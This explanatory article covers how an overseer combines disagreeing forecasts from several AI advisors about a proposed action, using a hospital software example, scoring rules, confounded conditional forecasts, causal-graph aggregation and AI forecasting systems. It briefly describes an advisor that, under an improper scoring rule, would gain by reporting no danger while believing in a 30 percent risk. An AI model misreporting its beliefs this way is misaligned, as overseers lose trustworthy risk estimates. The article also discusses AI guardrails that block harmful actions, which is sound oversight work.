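# Aggregating conflicting predictions from several AI advisors about the consequences of a proposed action

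## What is the overseer's problem when AI advisors disagree about an action?

The overseer is the person or body that decides whether to take a proposed action. The AI advisors only predict what the action would lead to. Aggregating their predictions means using them to reach one decision. This becomes difficult when the advisors disagree, for example when one gives a serious failure a 2 percent chance and another gives it a 30 percent chance.

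Statisticians were the first to study this problem, using human experts. In 1961 Stone proposed the opinion pool, a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, and *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of the field, traces the practice of combining judgements back to Francis Galton. By 1986, when Genest and Zidek published *Combining Probability Distributions*, there were enough rival solutions to need a taxonomy. *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement* (French, Hanea and colleagues, 2021) reserves the name "expert problem" for the case where a decision-maker outside the group asks for advice and is solely responsible for the consequences. This excludes a committee voting on its own decision, whose members can claim an equal say. AI advisors have no such claim, so an overseer may weight their predictions unequally and may correct an advisor's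 numbers if there is reason to think them biased.

The other origin is a proposal in AI safety. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined "Oracle AI", an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a practical use for the idea, in which a "Scientist AI" estimates the probability that another system's proposed action leads to harm. If that probability crosses a threshold, it raises a warning, which can block the action. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from the Montreal non-profit LawZero, announced that a team there led by Yoshua Bengio had produced a mathematical safety case for such a system.

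These designs compare a prediction with a threshold. An overseer who consults several predictors can get some predictions above the threshold and others below it. This situation is no longer far-fetched, since AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

### The parts of the problem

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) formalizes this problem. The overseer has a finite set of possible actions, a finite list of outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, and several predictors. For each action, every predictor gives a conditional prediction, which is the probability of each outcome if the overseer takes that action. A decision rule then maps all of these predictions to one action.

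The set of actions has to include a stated alternative to the proposed action, often doing nothing, because a 4 percent chance of failure may be alarming or excellent depending on what would happen otherwise.

A hospital can deploy new scheduling software or keep its old software. Deploying is worth +10 if the new software works and −100 if it fails seriously, in whatever unit the hospital uses to compare savings with harm. Keeping the old software is worth 0. Three advisors, A, B and C, estimate that the probability of serious failure after deployment is 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 respectively.

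Three advisors each predict two possible outcomes for two actions, which gives twelve probabilities, but the decision depends on only three. The probabilities of "works" and "fails badly" sum to one for each action, so each advisor's prediction for an action reduces to one number. Keeping the old software has a value of 0 whatever the advisors predict, so the overseer needs only each advisor's probability that the other action will work.

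Before consulting any advisor, the hospital must define "fails badly" in a way that somebody could later check, for instance as a set number of missed urgent appointments within ninety days. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on live forecasting questions, uses only propositions that will resolve to a plain yes or no. The same restriction helps here because advisors who have different failures in mind will give different numbers without disagreeing about anything. The hospital must also set the payoffs itself. French and colleagues describe it as recognised practice that experts say how likely something is and do not supply the value judgements. Suppose advisor C's real estimate is 0.06, but C reports 0.30 because a failure would be so terrible. The hospital has already included that harm in its payoff of −100, so it now counts the harm twice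 and turns down a deployment that C's own estimate supports.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of serious failure. The expected value of deploying is

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p.

Keeping the old software is worth 0, so the two actions tie when 110p = 10, or p = 10/110 (about 0.091). The hospital does better on average by deploying if p is below this break-even probability, and by keeping the old software if p is above it.

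| Advisor | Probability of serious failure | Expected value of deploying | Implied action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | +7.8 | deploy |
| B | 0.04 | +5.6 | deploy |
| C | 0.30 | −23.0 | keep |

In general, if success gains G and failure loses L relative to the alternative, the break-even probability of failure is G/(G + L), which depends only on the ratio of G to L. Here L is ten times G, so the hospital should deploy only if it thinks success is more than ten times as likely as failure.

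B's figure is twice A's, but the difference doesn't affect this decision because both are below 0.091. The gap between B and C matters because the break-even point falls inside it. Whether a disagreement matters therefore depends as much on the payoffs as on the forecasts. If a bad failure cost 20 instead of 100, the break-even probability would be one third, and deployment would be the better choice under all three forecasts. At a cost of 1,000, it would be just under 0.01, and keeping the old software would be better under all three. The forecasts lead to different decisions only if the cost of failure is between about 23 and 490. An overseer who is unsure of the payoffs can calculate this range before trying to find out which advisor is right.

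The method comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used the benefits and risks of a treatment, and the reliability and risks of a test, to derive two threshold probabilities of disease. A physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat above the higher one.

AI guardrails of the kind described above sometimes use a different threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the paper behind LawZero's announcement, describes a test that compares the log-odds of harm under the action with the log-odds of harm under abstention. The log-odds of p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the old software has a 0.01 chance of an equally serious failure, which the hospital has already counted in its value of 0. The excess log-odds of deploying are then about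 0.70 on A's forecast, 1.42 on B's and 3.75 on C's, so a limit of 2 would allow deployment on the first two forecasts and block it on the third. The comparison with abstention is useful because it does not count risks shared with the old software against the new one. But the test leaves out the +10, so whoever sets the limit has to decide beforehand how much benefit justifies how much added risk, whereas the break-even formula makes that trade explicit.

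### Calibration and scores

If the advisors cannot all be right, the overseer will want to know how good their past probabilities have been. Counting correct answers does not help, because A, B and C all put the probability of serious failure below 50%. As yes-or-no predictions, their forecasts would all be "no serious failure", so all three would be right or wrong together.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When an advisor gives an event a probability of 0.30, the event should happen about 30 percent of the time. Suppose an advisor has forecast the probability of failure for 100 past software launches. It said 0.05 for 60 of them, and 6 failed, a rate of 0.10. It said 0.30 for the other 40, and 8 failed, a rate of 0.20. The gaps between forecast and actual rates are 0.05 and 0.10. Weighting each gap by its share of the forecasts gives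 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, the expected calibration error. This advisor underestimates the risk of launches that look safe and overestimates the risk of those that look risky.

Good calibration is compatible with knowing very little. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten weather forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated without telling one day from another. The measure Brier introduced picks up the difference. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not, and lower is better. The constant forecast scores 0.21 on those ten days and the actual forecasts score about 0.095. (Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so the original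 figures are twice as large, 0.42 and 0.19, on a scale that runs to 2.)

The other common choice is the logarithmic score, or log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Again, lower is better. The two scores for the hospital's advisors would be as follows.

| Advisor | Brier, if it fails badly | Brier, if it works | Log, if it fails badly | Log, if it works |
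|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.02) | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| B (0.04) | 0.922 | 0.0016 | 3.22 | 0.04 |
| C (0.30) | 0.490 | 0.0900 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

The Brier score for one forecast cannot exceed 1, while the log score gives an infinite penalty to an advisor that assigns zero probability to a failure that then happens. A single launch is weak evidence of which advisor forecasts better under either score. If the software works, C scores worst even if its forecast of 0.30 was exactly right.

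Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper when every other report does worse. Suppose C's true estimate is 0.30 and C considers reporting some other number r. By its own lights C expects a Brier score of

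0.3 × (1 − r)² + 0.7 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.3)².

The second term is zero only at r = 0.3. If C copied A and reported 0.02, its expected score would worsen from 0.21 to about 0.29. Under the log score, it would worsen from 0.61 to 1.19.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the hospital scored its advisors by the absolute difference between forecast and result, C would expect a penalty of 0.3 × (1 − r) + 0.7 × r = 0.3 + 0.4r, which is smallest at r = 0. C would therefore do best to report no danger, even though it believes the danger is 30 percent. Brier designed his score to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system" in this sort of way. Hudson states that the guarantee holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. That condition may not hold when an advisor's forecast helps decide whether the hospital deploys.

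Proper scoring rules all rank the perfect forecaster first, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that they can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If the true probability of failure is 0.05, a forecast of 0.001 has a slightly better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.12 (0.050 against 0.052, where lower is better). But the forecast of 0.12 has a much better expected log score (0.23 against 0.35), because the log score heavily penalizes forecasts that nearly rule out something that then happens.

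### Forecasting, choosing and waiting

In that last comparison, the forecast with the better log score would lead the hospital to the wrong decision. If the true probability is 0.05, deployment is worth +4.5 on average, but a hospital that trusted the forecast of 0.12 would not deploy, while one that trusted 0.001 would. If failure did more harm, so that the break-even point was 0.01, the forecast of 0.001 would instead be the misleading one, because the hospital would deploy when it shouldn't. An advisor can therefore be better for estimating the probability and worse for choosing the action. Yang and colleagues construct a related case in which the better calibrated forecaster has a much worse Brier score but still leads a risk-averse decision-maker to better choices.

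Overseers can also conflate the two tasks by taking a vote. Two of the three forecasts imply "deploy", so deployment wins, but the vote doesn't account for how far each forecast is from the break-even point. If the hospital thinks each advisor is equally likely to have the right number, the expected value of deploying is the average of +7.8, +5.6 and −23, which is −3.2, so it should keep the old software. A simple average is only one of several ways to combine probabilities. In general, the overseer should settle on a probability without considering the payoffs, then compare it with the break-even point.

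The overseer can also gather more information before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer's physician can withhold treatment, give it, or test first. Testing is worthwhile only if the result could change what the physician does. For the hospital, suppose we ignore B and treat A's and C's figures as equally likely to be right. The chance of failure is then 0.16 and deployment has an expected value of −7.6, so the hospital keeps the old software for a value of 0. Now suppose a trial on one ward would show for certain which advisor is right. Half the time it would show that A is right, and the hospital would deploy with an expected value of +7.8. The other half, it would keep the old software. The average is +3.9, so the trial is worth up to 3.9 to the hospital. A trial that could only move the probability from 0.16 to 0.12 or 0.20 would be worth nothing, because the hospital would keep the old software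 either way.

An overseer who waits needs a default for the meantime. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the guardrail returns a "no prediction" symbol instead of a probability when it finds too much excess harm, which can trigger a safe fallback policy. The hospital's fallback is the old software, so on the day itself, waiting looks the same as deciding to keep that software. But a hospital that waits has a trial running and a date for reconsidering the question.

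## Does a forecast made "if we act" say what the action would cause?

The break-even rule assumes that an advisor's number is an estimate of what deployment would cause. If the hospital asks only "How likely is a serious failure if we deploy?", an advisor can answer accurately without estimating what deployment would cause.

Suppose a company offers every hospital an update to its scheduling system. Half of the hospitals have troubled computer systems, and 80 percent of those hospitals deploy the update because they want a remedy, compared with only 20 percent of the others. The update lowers the rate of serious failure in both groups.

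| Hospitals | Share of all hospitals | Share that deploy | Failure rate with update | Failure rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled | 50% | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| Others | 50% | 20% | 2% | 4% |

Out of every 100 hospitals, 50 deploy the update, and 40 of those 50 are troubled. The failure rate among hospitals that deploy is therefore

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%.

Of the 50 that do not deploy, only 10 are troubled, and their failure rate is

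0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 4% = 8.2%.

Hospitals with the update fail twice as often as hospitals without it. But if every hospital deployed it, the failure rate would be 11 percent, the average of 20 and 2 percent. If none did, the rate would be 14.5 percent, the average of 25 and 4 percent. The update looks harmful only because most of the hospitals that choose it were already in trouble.

The 16.4 percent is a conditional prediction, the probability of failure for a hospital about which we know only that it deployed. The causal effect is the difference that deployment itself makes, here a fall of 3.5 percentage points. Statisticians write P(F | D) for the probability of failure F when they observe deployment D, and P(F | do(D)) for the probability when somebody sets D from outside. If s is the state of a hospital's systems, then

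P(F | D) = Σ P(F | D, s) × P(s | D)

P(F | do(D)) = Σ P(F | D, s) × P(s).

Both lines use the same failure rates. The first weights them by the mix of hospitals that deploy (80 to 20) and the second by the mix of all hospitals (50 to 50). The state of the systems affects both the choice and the outcome, which makes it a confounder.

One advisor could report 16.4 percent and another 11 percent while agreeing on every number in the table. More data on failure rates would not resolve the difference, because the advisors are answering different questions. If the overseer picks the wrong answer and compares 16.4 with 8.2 percent, then at a loss of 100 per failure the update appears to add 8.2 in harm, when it actually reduces harm by 3.5.

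The gap disappears if a hospital knows its own state and tells the advisors. A troubled hospital then faces a 20 percent risk with the update and 25 percent without it, whichever question it asks, because the advisors learn nothing more about its systems from its choice.

### The same confusion in decision markets

Economists and bloggers have argued for years about this problem in prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Robin Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* traces the idea of using such markets to advise a decision back to his 1999 article. Traders bet on the outcome under each option, and the market refunds the bets on any option the decision-maker rejects. Hanson calls the version for governments "futarchy".

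*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, objected that conditional prediction market prices do not measure what an action would cause. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight illustrates the objection with a company chair who may fire the chief executive. A trader could think that a replacement would do slightly better and still bet on a lower share price if the firing happens, because the firing would support a rumour that the chair hates the chief executive, and a chair with that motive might damage the company in other ways too.

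The problem remains even when the market makes the decision. Dynomight imagines an ordinary coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time and a trick coin that has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher contract price, pay $1 for heads, and refund bets on the other coin. The ordinary coin is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for the trick coin. If other traders discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win.

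Dynomight also proves that no payout scheme that refunds bets on rejected options can fix this. The payouts never depend on what would have happened under a rejected option, so two traders who disagree only about that would bid the same amount.

Hanson accepts that the trick coin's price is biased, but attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set the price and before somebody decides. His remedies are to announce the time of the decision just beforehand, let people with inside information trade, or make some decisions at random. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer "wait" as an option at each possible moment. Dynomight is right that a conditional price need not measure what the action would cause, and Hanson has identified circumstances in which the difference between the price and the causal effect should be small.

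The same sequence can occur with AI advisors, even when no money changes hands. Suppose the hospital plans to run the ward trial that would show whether A or C is right, and will deploy only if the trial favours A. If the hospital asks an advisor who knows this plan how likely a serious failure is "if we deploy", the correct conditional answer is A's 0.02. Deploying today, without the trial, still carries the average risk of 0.16. A hospital that confused the two risks would skip the trial and deploy at a risk above its break-even point. Hanson's "wait" option applies here too, so the hospital should ask separately about deploying today, keeping the old software, and running the trial first.

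### Wording the question

A causal question has to fix the moment of choice and stop the advisor from reading anything into the choice. The hospital could ask:

> Take this hospital as it is today, as the attached records describe it. Suppose a coin toss this afternoon decides whether it deploys the new software or keeps the old software for ninety days. What is the probability of serious failure, as defined below, if the toss selects deployment, and what is it if the toss selects the old software? Infer nothing about the hospital from the result of the toss. Assume staff, patients and suppliers react as they normally would.

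The toss can be imaginary. It makes the hospital's choice independent of the hospital's state, as random assignment does in an experiment. The records make the answer specific to this hospital rather than hospitals in general.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how badly a plain "if" can mislead. The company, which sells AI forecasts, asked the model Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused primarily by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. The model put the probability at 62 percent if the United States legislated a pause in frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and at 8 percent if it did not. It gave the pause a 1.5 percent chance, and reasoned that a country that suddenly passed one had probably just suffered a shock. It did not predict that the pause itself would cause a disaster.

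FutureSearch now tells its forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and account for other people's reactions. It limits the method to cases where a specific person supplies the context, will decide soon, and cannot easily reverse the decision. These conditions are sensible, and a hospital choosing software could meet most of them. But the company's evidence that the wording works is its own reading of the model's reasoning, and the company did not rerun the pause question.

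Asking for a forecast with "all else equal" would be a mistake. *Forecasting the way I think about it* argues that nobody can score such a forecast, because the policy will never be the only thing that changes. The coin-toss wording holds fixed only what came before the choice. If new software leads staff to change their habits or a supplier to raise its prices, those changes are part of its effect. Forecasts made with this wording are still difficult to score, because the hospital will see only the result of the option it takes.

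An overseer can also ask the same advisor both versions of the question. If the advisor gives a probability of 0.30 for the plain "if we deploy" version and 0.08 for the coin-toss version, it is inferring something from the choice to deploy, and the overseer can ask what that is.

### How well AI predicts the effects of actions

AI models that do well on ordinary forecasting questions may still do poorly on conditional ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions around November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The models seemed not to fully grasp the concept. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, but thought models were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

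The institute tests causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, which gives them a comparison that history does not. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tried two changes: switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. For all nine models, forecasts that took account of the change were on average closer to the result than forecasts that did not. But in one republic test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.360, compared with 0.169 on the baseline questions, which was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50 percent. The paper presents these tests as demonstrations.

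In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger study, in a second paper titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, that put conditional questions about Freeciv to 24 models. The researchers revealed one true fact about the later course of a game, asked for a revised forecast, and estimated the right answer from 1,000 replays of each of eight games. Where the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time, but by the wrong amount, and on average the revisions did not improve the forecasts. No model beat the base rate, which is how often the event happened in other games. The models also did worse than the base rate on ordinary Freeciv questions of middling probability, so they probably did poorly partly because they are weak at forecasting the game at all.

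The study tested causal questions with an epidemic simulator called Starsim. The models forecast new infections after reading one added sentence, which said that a quarter, half or 90 percent of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. Without vaccination, though, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report. The vaccine questions also lacked the selection problem in the example of the troubled hospitals, because the researchers imposed the vaccine themselves. A model could do well on them and still confuse selection with effect when an overseer asks about a choice that people make for reasons.

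Randomised experiments can test forecasts of an action's effects against real outcomes. Assigning each hospital by coin toss would give both groups a similar mix of troubled systems, so the difference in their outcomes would estimate the causal effect. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters. The same study found low correlations for field experiments, which measure what people do outside surveys, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reached 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments but did worse on subjects such as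 ethnicity and social norms.

Newer models can also estimate the size of an effect. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely an outcome varies between people). Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. However, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated participants recovered the direction of effects in foreign-policy experiments but could misjudge their size.

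A model can forecast an experiment well without considering the treatment, because it can learn how large effects usually are for a given illness and outcome. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measured this by asking models about drug trials once with the treatment described and once with it hidden. Compared with always guessing the average effect, Claude Sonnet 5 removed 57 percent of the squared error when it could see the drug and 46 percent when it could not, so knowing the drug cut the remaining error by about a fifth. Koyun treats this as a lower bound on the benefit of knowing the drug, since a smaller model could guess the hidden drug's class from the rest of the description 45 percent of the time. On the other hand, Sonnet 5 may have seen some of the results in training. Its 90 percent intervals contained the true result only 70 percent of the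 time, whereas Vivalt found that the models' intervals for economics studies were about as reliable as stated.

An overseer can borrow Koyun's method. The hospital could repeat its question without any details of the new software, so that the advisor knows only that some change is coming. If C still forecasts 0.30, its forecast depends little on what this software does.

### When advisors disagree about what causes what

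Careful wording cannot help if the advisors hold different views of the causes. Suppose one advisor thinks hospitals deploy the update because their systems are already in trouble, and another thinks the update causes the trouble. Both accept every figure in the records. On the first view, the update lowers the failure rate by 3.5 points. On the second, the trouble is part of the harm the update does, so the update doubles the risk of failure from 8.2 to 16.4 percent. The hospital could settle this by checking whether the trouble began before the update.

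With more variables, an overseer may want to combine the advisors' causal views into one. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, represent each expert's view as a graph with arrows from direct causes to their effects. The graph must be acyclic, which means that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The obvious method is a majority vote on each arrow, and it can fail even when every advisor is consistent:

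| Advisor | Causal view |
|---|---|
| A | staff overwork → booking errors → missed appointments |
| B | booking errors → missed appointments → staff overwork |
| C | missed appointments → staff overwork → booking errors |

Advisors A and C say that overwork causes errors, A and B say that errors cause missed appointments, and B and C say that missed appointments cause overwork. Each claim has a two-to-one majority, but together the three claims form a cycle that no advisor believes in.

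Bradley and colleagues prove that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. With three or more variables, no rule meets all four of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of acyclic graphs.
- It always produces an acyclic graph.
- It decides each arrow only from the votes on that arrow, without favouring yes or no.
- It does not simply copy one fixed expert.

An overseer must therefore give up one of them. Bradley and colleagues advise against allowing cycles, but find uses for the other three exits.

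The first way to prevent cycles is to limit the combinations of views that can arise. If the experts agree on the order in which events happen, and accept arrows only from earlier events to later ones, no vote can produce a cycle. This works well for the hospital. Overwork may cause errors in March that cause more overwork in April, but "overwork in March" and "overwork in April" are then separate variables. Majority voting also avoids cycles if the experts can be lined up so that, for each arrow, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The result is then the view of the expert in the middle.

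The overseer can also avoid cycles by treating arrows unequally. One method is to require a supermajority. With m variables, the share of votes in favour of an arrow must exceed (m − 1)/m to rule out cycles. For three variables that is more than two thirds, so our three advisors would have to be unanimous, and no arrows would be accepted. Another method is to vote on the arrows in sequence and reject any that would complete a cycle. The last of the three arrows is then rejected, so whoever sets the order controls the result. A third method picks the acyclic graph with the fewest total disagreements with the advisors. Here it produces a three-way tie between the advisors' own graphs.

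The last option is to let one trusted advisor draw the causal graph and to ask all the advisors for the probabilities. This may be reasonable if one advisor has a much better record on causal questions.

Voting on each arrow separately can also lose a conclusion that every advisor shares, and Bradley and colleagues offer no remedy for this. All three advisors might agree that the new software would lead to missed appointments, but one might expect this to happen through overwork, another through booking errors and the third through failed reminders. No arrow would win a majority, so the combined graph would not show the software leading to missed appointments.

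Averaging the advisors' probabilities without using their graphs can also discard a causal belief they share. Suppose two advisors agree that a serious failure requires both a server outage and a staff shortage, and that these are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.1, so the probability of failure is 0.01. The other gives each event 0.5, so it is 0.25. The average probability of failure is 0.13, well above the hospital's break-even point of 0.091. If the hospital instead averages the probabilities of each event first, it gets 0.3 for both. Multiplying these, as independence allows, gives a probability of failure of 0.09, just below the break-even point.

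The first method treats outages and shortages as linked, although both advisors say they are not. Genest and Wagner showed in 1984 that many pooling rules have this effect and, according to Bradley and colleagues, concluded that a rule need not preserve independence. Bradley and colleagues disagree when the independence rests on a shared view of the causes. They would first settle the causal graph and then pool the probability of each variable given its direct causes, which leads to 0.09.

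The correct figure is 0.13 if the hospital thinks that one advisor is right about both events and the other wrong about both, because an outage would then be evidence for the more pessimistic advisor and so would make a staff shortage more likely. It is 0.09 if being right about servers is no evidence of being right about staff.

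## Why do the advisors disagree, and can shared evidence or argument settle it?

Advisors may disagree because they hold different views about causes, because they read the question differently, or because one of them might give another number if the overseer asked again. Each possible source of disagreement has its own test.

| Possible source | Test | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | Ask each advisor the same question several times | One advisor's answers spread as widely as the gap between advisors |
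| Different readings of the question | Have each advisor restate the outcome, the deadline and the alternative | The restatements differ |
| Different evidence | Give every advisor all the documents | The forecasts move closer together |
| Different base rates | Ask each advisor which past cases it started from | The advisors name different groups of cases |
| Different causal stories | Ask what observation would change the answer | The advisors expect different results from the same observation |

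An overseer should run the easy tests before asking advisors to justify their predictions. Otherwise, the overseer may ask an advisor to justify a number that would change if the question were repeated.

### Testing A, B and C

Suppose the hospital asks each advisor its question ten times, and the advisors have no memory of their earlier answers. A's answers average 0.02 and range from 0.01 to 0.05, B's average 0.04 and range from 0.02 to 0.07, and C's average 0.30 and range from 0.24 to 0.37. If the hospital had asked only once, A could easily have come out above B. But C's lowest answer is far above the highest from A or B, so chance does not explain why C's estimates are higher.

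Next, each advisor restates the question. A slip here could reverse an advisor's recommendation. If C had forecast a serious failure within a year instead of within ninety days, and the risk were the same every day, its 0.30 would correspond to a ninety-day risk of

1 − 0.7^(90/365) ≈ 0.084.

That is below the break-even probability of 0.091, so all three advisors would favour deployment. Suppose, however, that all three restate the question correctly.

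The hospital then asks each advisor which documents it relied on and sends the full set, without the forecasts, to all three in fresh sessions. If A received C's forecast of 0.30 along with C's documents, the hospital could not tell which of the two had changed A's forecast.

The base rates differ a great deal, and each comes from a different group of past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. A used the vendor's last 200 software updates, of which 4 failed badly (2 percent). B used 50 hospitals that already have this product, of which 2 had a serious failure (4 percent). C used 40 hospitals that replaced their whole booking system, of which 12 had a serious failure (30 percent). B's reference class is so small that its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 percent, a range that includes the break-even point.

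There is no general rule for choosing between reference classes, or for how far to trust a count of past cases. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, built a forecaster that relies on such counts only when it can find at least 20 comparable outcomes, and compared it with a method that merges five specialised forecasts. The counts had the better Brier score on questions from FRED, a database of American economic statistics (0.229 against 0.256), and the worse one on questions from DBnomics, another such database (0.247 against 0.233). The best reference class for the hospital is the one whose failures had causes that could also occur there.

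Suppose A treats the deployment as an update because it expects the existing bookings to carry over without trouble, while C expects the move to a new database to lose some of them, as happened in most of the 12 failed replacements. When the hospital asks what would change their forecasts, all three advisors suggest copying one week of bookings into the new software and counting how many go missing.

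| Advisor | Forecast now | If the copy works | If it loses bookings | Implied chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The last column follows from the others. An advisor's current forecast has to be the average of its two revised forecasts, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. The chance of loss is therefore

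(forecast now − forecast if it works) / (forecast if it loses bookings − forecast if it works).

For C, this chance is 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45. The advisors roughly agree about what would happen if the copy lost bookings, but disagree about how likely it is to lose any. The hospital can also ask C for this chance directly. If C answers 0.10, its numbers are inconsistent, because they would imply a forecast of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.105 instead of 0.30.

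The check would settle the decision, even though the three forecasts, now 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, would still differ. If the copy works, all three would be below 0.091 and the hospital should deploy. If bookings go missing, all three would be above 0.091 and the hospital should keep the old software.

An advisor's account of what would change its prediction is also a prediction, and may be wrong. The hospital can test it by telling a fresh copy of C that the bookings transferred without loss. If that copy still gives 0.30, lost bookings were not the reason for C's number.

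### A supervisor that looks for the disagreement

Some AI forecasting systems carry out part of this work automatically. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one that they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It works as follows:

1. Ten agents, all running the same model, research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches, decides from the results what to look up next, and gives a probability with its reasoning.
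2. A supervisor, which is also a language model, reads the ten chains of reasoning and identifies where they differ.
3. The supervisor runs new searches on those points, often to look up a base rate or to check a fact that one of the agents asserted.
4. The supervisor gives a new probability and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. If its confidence is high, the new probability replaces the average of the ten forecasts. Otherwise the average stands.

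A statistical correction then moves the result away from 0.5, because language models tend to hedge.

Since the agents all use the same model, their disagreements do not come from differences in training. Alur and colleagues attribute them to some agents missing a key fact, some holding on to a wrong base rate, and randomness. They used 498 questions to compare several ways of dealing with the disagreements, before applying the final correction.

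| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One agent's forecast, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Plain average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads the ten and merges them | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor searches, with the average as fallback | 0.1125 |

A model that only read the forecasts and merged them did worse than the plain average. Alur and colleagues inspected its reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. If a hospital asks a fourth model to combine the reports from A, B and C into one forecast, that model could likewise give too much weight to C's 0.30.

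The searching supervisor beat the averaged forecast because it brought in new evidence, but only by 0.0015, while averaging had already gained 0.0042 over a single forecast. A second random selection of single forecasts scored 0.1199 instead of 0.1182, a difference of 0.0017 from chance alone, although averages of ten should vary less than that. Repeating the forecast is the more dependable improvement, and most of the gain comes from the first few runs. On a larger set of questions, accuracy improved sharply between one run and five and only modestly from there to fifteen.

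These questions are all about whether an event will happen by some date, not what an action would cause. Alur and colleagues say that their system would need significant further work to handle conditional questions. The supervisor's searches should still be useful to the hospital, because a fact such as the number of failed replacements is the same for either kind of question.

Another design makes the agents disagree for reasons known in advance. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a planner assigns two to four agents different angles, such as base rates, causes, recent indicators or neglected risks. An aggregator then compares their reports and searches again where they conflict. On 80 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, this design scored higher than a majority vote over five identical agents and used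 about 47 tool calls per question instead of 81. By June 2026 the system ranked first over eight weeks on FutureX, a live forecasting contest. Here too, the forecasts were of events rather than of what an action would cause.

The hospital could ask each of its advisors to consider the action from a different angle, but their probabilities may then not be comparable. An advisor told to look for risks, for example, will probably find some, so its evidence is useful but the hospital should be careful with its probability.

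### When the decisive facts are scattered

Exchanging documents may matter most when the advisors seem to agree. Suppose three advisors have read the same favourable reports, which put the odds of a serious failure at 1 to 49, a probability of 0.02. Each also knows one unfavourable fact that the others do not. Each fact triples the odds of failure, and the three facts are independent.

Every advisor then puts the odds at 3 to 49, a probability of about 0.06, and recommends deployment. But an advisor who knew all three facts would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 49 by 27 and get 27 to 49, a probability of about 0.36, which is far above the break-even point. No weighted average of the three forecasts can reach 0.36, because all three are about 0.06.

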